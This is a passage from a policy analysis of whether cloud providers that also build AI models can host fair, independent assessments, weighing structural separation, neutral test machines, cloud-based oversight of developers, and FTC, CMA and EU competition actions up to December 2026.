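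The other problems would mostly remain. Google's secret code would still have run inside the enclave, and Google would still have had a say in the choice of model and the report. OpenAI similarly controls its assessors' access, though it doesn't own a cloud.

A new owner would not necessarily be neutral, either. FTC staff found that cloud companies got significant equity and shares of revenue from their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in some cases ways to influence the developer, such as board seats or consultation rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. A separated Google Cloud might depend on Gemini's developer as a huge customer or own part of it, and would then still gain if Gemini scored well. To make assessments more objective, the law would have to limit these stakes and payments as well as outright ownership.

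A break-up seems disproportionate if its only purpose is to improve assessment. An independent verifier and a test on another company's cloud would address most of the same risks at far lower cost. The strongest counterargument is that Google can refuse both, whereas a legal separation would not need its consent and would cover every later test. But a law requiring certain tests to run on neutral machines would have the same advantage and leave the companies intact.

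### Efficiency, security and investment

Opponents argue that separation would sacrifice the benefits of size and integration. The CMA found that larger cloud providers have lower average costs. Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar who has written about break-ups in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that splitting up a company with large economies of scale can leave society worse off. An AI company that designs its chips, data centres and models together can fit each to the others.

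But companies can get some of these benefits by contract. The FTC reported that Anthropic planned to train and run its models on Amazon's chips, and that such partnerships included plans to develop chips together. Anthropic and OpenAI make models at least as good as those of the integrated companies. This is fairly strong evidence that a leading developer does not need to own a cloud, though both developers have relied on cloud companies' money.

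Security is a stronger objection to moving tests than to separating cloud and model businesses. Every additional machine that holds a model's weights gives thieves another target, and a test on Azure would add one, even if only for a few hours. After a structural separation, Gemini could stay in the same buildings with the same guards, and only the owner would change. The two companies would have to agree who was responsible for a break-in, but Anthropic and its suppliers already have to do that.

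Investment is the hardest of the three to judge. Google might build fewer data centres if it could not use them for its own models, and its cloud profits help pay for research. By January 2025, according to figures the FTC collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. A strict separation that also banned stakes in other developers would have stopped all three investments. Other investors might have replaced some of the money, but perhaps not all of it, and perhaps not as quickly.

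Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a similar argument against much milder EU rules, quoted in ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. AWS has an obvious interest in saying so. The CMA noted that heavy investment by the largest companies can benefit customers but also discourage new competitors.

### Should cloud providers oversee AI developers?

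*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and the developers of the most advanced models, which would give cloud companies more power over AI. These developers need enormous amounts of computing, and a few companies supply most of it, so a government could learn a lot by working with those few.

The cloud companies would protect the models on their machines and keep records for the authorities. They would check who their customers are, estimate how much computing each uses, and try to tell whether each is training a model or only running one. They could also refuse service to customers that broke the rules.

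This could help assessors. If Microsoft kept a reliable record of the model files that OpenAI ran on Azure, an assessor could check whether OpenAI had tested one model and sold another. The record would come from a second company, but Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and might not want a switch to be discovered.

The arrangement works badly when the cloud company also develops AI models. If Amazon monitored Anthropic's use of computing, it could learn when a competitor was training a large new model. FTC staff warned that cloud partners already received technical and business information that they might use to develop competing products. Amazon would also have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to cut Anthropic off.

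When Google runs Gemini, there is no outside customer to check, so Google would be reporting on itself, using records it could change. *Governing Through the Cloud* covers the regulation of cloud providers themselves in less than one of its roughly 40 pages. A workable rule would have the cloud company report on other developers, while a government body or an independent auditor examined the company's own models directly. The staff who monitored competitors would also have to work separately from the company's model developers, so the proposal would probably need at least some functional separation.

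### What have competition authorities done?

Authorities in the United States, Britain and the EU have investigated cloud companies' position in AI or in computing more generally, but none of them did so to decide who should host or verify an AI assessment.

| Authority | Whom it examined | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic | Published a staff study in January 2025, which created no new duties |
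| UK Competition and Markets Authority | The cloud market, especially AWS and Microsoft | Monitoring voluntary changes; next update due in spring 2027 |
| European Commission | AWS and Microsoft Azure | Preliminary finding that stricter rules should apply; final decision pending |

The FTC's study was a fact-finding exercise and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. It has no section on testing models. It is useful to assessors mainly for its evidence about the money and information that pass between a developer and its host. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) emphasised AI's promise for innovation and growth, and Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), written that August, described the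 study's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

In Britain, the CMA's inquiry group concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure, while Google had 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, partly because of technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data out. The group recommended that the CMA investigate whether AWS and Microsoft had "strategic market status", a designation that would let the CMA impose binding rules on them.

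The CMA's board chose a softer course, accepting voluntary steps by both companies in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published in March. The companies would drop the fees for customers who switch, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to those of competitors. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, reports a debate about whether this was enough. By October the CMA saw meaningful improvements but wanted more, and it could still open a full investigation. In November it asked for evidence on the tools that control access across different clouds. Its separate case on Microsoft's business software, which includes the Copilot assistant, must end by 13 February 2027.

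These changes would make it slightly easier to run a test on a second cloud, but the fees matter little to an assessor because its questions fit in a small file. The CMA concluded that cloud credits were not currently harming competition, but the credits can still make an assessor dependent on the company it assesses.

The EU may soon go further by designating AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on large digital services that businesses depend on to reach customers. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* describes the European Commission's preliminary view, announced on 25 June 2026, that both should be designated. The Commission said that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. On 30 November, Reuters reported that the Commission was preparing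 to confirm the designation. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* relays that the decision could come within weeks, and the companies would then have six months to comply.

Gatekeepers must make it easier for customers to move data and combine services. The Act also bars them from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers. This could stop Amazon from using what it learns as Claude's host to improve Nova. It is less clear that the rule would protect an assessor's questions, because an assessor does not compete with Amazon.

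The EU case does not cover Google Cloud, where the Gemini pilot took place, and the British inquiry did not recommend action against it either. Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google Cloud and Gemini (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*). CISPE (2025), a trade body for European cloud companies, made a similar complaint about the CMA. Both have commercial reasons to want more scrutiny of Google, and Google's smaller market share is a reasonable ground for competition authorities to leave it out.

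Rules about where a test runs would therefore fit better in AI law, which can apply to a developer whatever its share of the cloud market. The final version of the European Commission's draft rules on access to weights and hosting machines could also let the Commission require a test to run on a computer the developer does not own.
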